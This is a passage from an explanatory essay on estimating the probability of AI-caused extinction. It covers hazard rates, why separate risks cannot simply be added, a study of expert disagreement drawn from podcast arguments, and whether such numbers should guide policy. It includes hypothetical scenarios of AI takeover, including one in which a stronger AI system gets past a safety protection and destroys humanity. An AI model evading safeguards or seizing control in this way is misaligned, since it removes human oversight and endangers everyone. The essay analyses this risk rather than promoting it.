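In this formula, g is the growth rate and ε measures how strongly consumption adds to the danger. If ε is 0.001, a figure we chose for illustration, humanity can expect to last about 177 years at 5 percent growth and about 72 years at 30 percent.

Estimates with different deadlines are hard to compare, partly because a small yearly risk adds up over time. Carlsmith's original estimate was a 5 percent chance of catastrophe between 2021 and 2070, which is equivalent to a steady hazard rate of about 0.1 percent a year. If that rate continued for a thousand years, the chance of catastrophe would be about 65 percent. Carlsmith doesn't assume that it would, but someone who did could agree with him about the risk by 2070 and still give an extremely pessimistic long-run estimate.

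The probability depends heavily on whether the danger is concentrated in one transition or continues afterwards. If people either solve alignment once or fail, the risk could fall almost to zero after a few decades. Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk to continue, because developers would keep building more powerful systems and each new ability could outpace existing safeguards for a while. We don't think either pattern can be ruled out, and we have no past takeovers to help us judge which is more realistic.

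### Why separate risks can't simply be added

Since there are several routes to extinction, it is tempting to estimate each one and add up the results. For two events A and B, the correct formula is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose a takeover, an engineered plague and an automated war each have a 10 percent chance of being able to end humanity. If no two could occur in the same future, the total chance would be 30 percent. If they were independent, it would be about 27 percent. If all three arose in exactly the same futures, for instance because one reckless arms race caused them all, it would be 10 percent.

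The chances of the different routes to extinction can be added together if each is the chance that this route, and no other, ends humanity. But people usually estimate the chance of each route as if nothing else could happen first. A nuclear war in 2035 might destroy the chip factories that an AI takeover in 2045 would have needed, so the chance of that takeover depends partly on the chance of the war.

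Adding the probabilities of separate disasters can also give too low a total, because it leaves out combinations, such as a plague followed by a war among the survivors, that could be deadlier than either disaster alone. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk is a more gradual kind of combination, in which smaller harms leave society too weak to withstand a later shock.

Safeguards also affect one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody is alarmed enough to ban more powerful AI. In 2040 a stronger system gets past the same protection and destroys humanity. They suggest using the accidents and near misses that do occur to win support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing an accident saves lives and any single one might do little to bring about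 a ban. Better oversight could therefore make a ban less likely, so a forecaster would be wrong to change one of the four numbers and leave the others alone.

AI could also reduce the risk of extinction from other causes, for example by helping to stop a natural pandemic. If AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, building it could therefore raise the total risk by less than 5 percentage points.

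### Where the experts' reasoning parts

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines what people disagree about, using language models to analyse 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each guest's views on AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, including some that the guest had left unspoken. Of the 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

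The researchers then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in more than 9,000 pairs, whether or not the two guests had ever met. They looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the guests settled all their other differences. If people disagreed equally often about every kind of premise, the two columns below would match:

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
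|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements are over forecasts or beliefs about causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and largely agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects progress to be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects many well-behaved AI systems to contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep changing themselves, and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

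The guests are a small and unusual group. One host chose them, and not all of them are AI experts. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which is good evidence that the models summarised the guests fairly, but weaker evidence that the models sorted the disagreements correctly. The result agrees with the earlier project that brought together 22 concerned and sceptical forecasters. The forecasters also differed mainly about causes and forecasts, and months of discussion did little to change their minds.

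According to Growiec and Prettner's summary, the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. The disagreement is partly linked to how familiar the experts are with the main ideas of AI safety. Learning about those ideas may make people more worried, but people who are already worried may also be more likely to read about them.

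### Should such numbers guide policy?

The RAND team doubted that such forecasts helped anyone make policy, and some of its recommendations, such as reducing the number of warheads, would be sensible at any probability. But a government considering a halt to AI development would have to decide how much benefit to give up, and for that it would need at least a rough idea of the risk.

Carlsmith gives numbers mainly because words are less precise. Two people can both call a risk "significant" when one means 1 percent and the other means 50 percent. He asks readers to treat his figures as tentative, but points out that people who make decisions about the future are betting on it even if they don't write down the odds.

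Growiec and Prettner argue that policymakers may not need a precise probability. They imagine a planner who cares about everyone's welfare and has to choose between two futures. In one, people stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over and the economy grows by 30 percent a year, but there is a chance that everyone dies at once. The highest chance of extinction that the planner would accept is:

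1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

W₀ is the value of the future without a takeover, and W₁ is the value of a future in which a well-behaved AI takes over. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a number called risk aversion. If the planner discounts the future by 3 percent a year, the results are:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
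|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(For the middle row, the text of the paper has 0.0028 percent, which doesn't match its own table.)

Growiec and Prettner think a value above 1 is the most realistic. A planner with a value of 1.5 would reject a 1 percent risk as firmly as a 50 percent one, because both are far too high. This is a strong argument against waiting for forecasters to agree. But a planner with a value of 1 would accept a 20 percent risk and reject a 50 percent one, so the probability would matter. They also assume that humanity faces no risk of extinction if AI doesn't take over. If AI could prevent other disasters, the planner should accept somewhat more risk from it. Growiec and Prettner advise caution about their results, since nobody knows whether the way people weigh their own income is a good guide to how humanity should weigh its survival.

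Harms detests asking people for their p(doom), because a single number combines what AI would do with what people will do about it. Adelstein's first stage, for example, includes the possibility of a worldwide ban. If governments decided against a ban because his total was low, they would remove one of the reasons it was low.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that decision-makers should ask for the probability of doom under each policy they could choose. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 1 percent with a ban and 9 percent without one, and that there is a 50 percent chance governments will agree to a ban. The forecaster's overall estimate is 5 percent, but a government deciding whether to sign needs to know the 8-point difference between having a ban and not having one.
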